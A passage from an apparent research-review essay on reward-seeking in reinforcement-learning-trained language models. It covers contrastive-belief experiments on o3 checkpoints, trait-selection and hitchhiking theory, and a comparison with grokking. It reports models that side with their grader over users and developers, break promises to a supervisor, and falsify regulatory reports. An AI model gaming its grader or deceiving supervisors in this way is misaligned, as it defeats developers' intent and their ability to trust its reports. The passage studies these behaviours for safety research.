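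Even if the method works, generalising as people do would not by itself give a model the goals its designers intended, because people generalise well and still have very different goals, some of them harmful. A small dataset could make this worse by leaving out the rare examples that distinguish the intended solution from a shortcut, although careful filtering could also be used to include them. If a model performed badly until the end of training, developers would also have little time to study its behaviour before it became capable.

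### Testing whether a model follows its grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores the model's attempts, and a reward-seeking model does whatever it expects the grader to reward. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking model acts the same as one that behaves as the developers intended, so ordinary tests cannot tell them apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished them by changing what a model believes about its grader. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, collaborated on the study.

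Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may not believe it or may recognise a test. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks, that described what the grader rewarded. The documents did not describe how AI models behaved, because a model could have imitated the described behaviour.

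They began with harmless choices of coding style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure was the difference between the two copies:

gap = (rate of comprehensions when only the grader prefers them) − (rate when only users prefer them)

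A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the opposing one. Stating the opposing preference is essential because, in early attempts that described only one party's wishes, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style required by a fictional European law. It inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law.

The researchers checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. They took three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and trained one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified the favoured party each time. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit graders. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and changed much less in the other. This difference matched Redwood's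 impression of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

They then applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, which had had no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader rose from early to late checkpoints. When the documents described conflicts among users, leadership and the law that didn't involve the grader, the gaps changed much less between checkpoints.

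The clearest result concerns honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but cannot finish its task without the tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of broken promises:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
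| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, its odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled at the early checkpoint and increased by a factor of nearly 70 at the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same trend.

A later checkpoint is also more capable, so it might make better use of whatever the documents teach, but that should also have widened the gaps between the other parties, which changed comparatively little. A more serious limitation is that the documents affected behaviour in other ways. At the early checkpoint, both versions broke far fewer promises than the model had before fine-tuning, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty. The measure also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model may treat approval as its goal or use it to protect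 some other goal, so the results are better evidence of a loophole solution than of deceptive alignment.

The rise was not obvious from what the model wrote. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the o3 run mentioned the grader in 30% and 32% of their written reasoning. Anthropic has also reported that Claude Fable 5's internal distinction between tasks that were easy and hard to exploit grew during training, and that interfering with the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour.

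The trend may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project published in December 2026, vigji tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not reproduce the effect. The two models were trained differently, so both results could be right. The results give more reason to measure reward-seeking in each training run than to assume that it always rises.

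### Which habits should spread

Højmark and colleagues expect continued training to increase reward-seeking because following the grader is a general strategy that scores well on many tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, states this kind of argument mathematically. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers verified it on several reinforcement learning setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

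The simulations in *Physics of RL* had supported the same conclusion, and they suggest how much variety might be needed. The less likely the model is to reason about reward at the start, the more variety it takes for that reasoning to become dominant. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

A habit can also spread without causing any of the success that training rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits change under selection. In its simplest form,

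change in the average trait = Cov(reward, trait) ÷ average reward

where Cov, the covariance, is positive if attempts with the trait tend to earn more. As a made-up example, suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts, and that these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. The average reward is 0.52. If each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the share that involve the grader rises to 0.2 × 0.6 ÷ 0.52, or about 23%, after one round. After ten rounds with the same success rates, it is about 61%.

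The equation requires only that the habit and success occur together. In one simulation, reward depended only on an action's quality, yet an unrewarded trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively. The trait could not spread if no attempt showed it. This suggests that one way to keep a bad habit out of a model is to make sure it is absent before reinforcement learning starts.

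The same kind of training can also remove a shortcut. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that learns to find cheese on a grid. The cheese is in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and equally likely to be anywhere in the others. At first the agent moves up and left at random. Then it heads reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it can, and finally it goes straight to the cheese. This last change, toward the intended solution, happened because heading for the corner still lost reward in many episodes. The agent's policy became more complex at each stage, as measured by the local learning coefficient, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also rely on. Grokking, by contrast, is usually explained as a move to a solution with smaller weights.

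### How close is this to grokking?

The table compares arithmetic grokking with the two language-related experiments and the o3 run.

| | Modular addition | Combining facts | OLMoE pretraining | o3 reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What still pushes the model to change? | Mostly weight decay, and the little loss that remains | The same | Loss on new text | Reward, wherever some attempts score better than others |
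| Do the data repeat? | Yes, thousands of times | Yes, over 1,000 times | Hardly | Tasks can repeat, but the model keeps producing new attempts |
| Does a memorising solution come first? | Yes | Yes | Not in the same sense | Nothing suggests so |
| Is the end point intended? | Yes | Only for facts seen in combinations | Broadly, as measured by benchmarks | Not when the grader and the developers disagree |

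The o3 run resembles grokking least on the first three points and is the most worrying on the fourth. Its early checkpoint was already capable, not a memorising model about to be replaced by a general one. W1 requires the later change to come after apparent convergence, but this one came while training was still meant to improve the model. Wang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Gwern all invoke grokking directly, but Højmark and colleagues do not mention it in their post, and their explanation does not need it.

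Van der Weij and colleagues' prediction also differs from the usual explanation of grokking, because it is about how common a strategy becomes while training still rewards it. It does not require repeated data or an earlier memorising solution. It also does not imply that the end point is bad, since good habits can also work across many environments.

The largest practical difference is in what pushes the model to change. GRPO, the method in the hitchhiking simulation, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the higher-scoring ones. If the grader sometimes scores a loophole higher, those comparisons push the model toward it, and developers can reduce the pressure by correcting the grader. If the grader is perfect, a reward-seeking model and an intended one earn the same reward, so reward does not push training to replace one with the other. Only weaker influences, such as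 weight decay or how easily the model learns each solution, would then favor one over the other.
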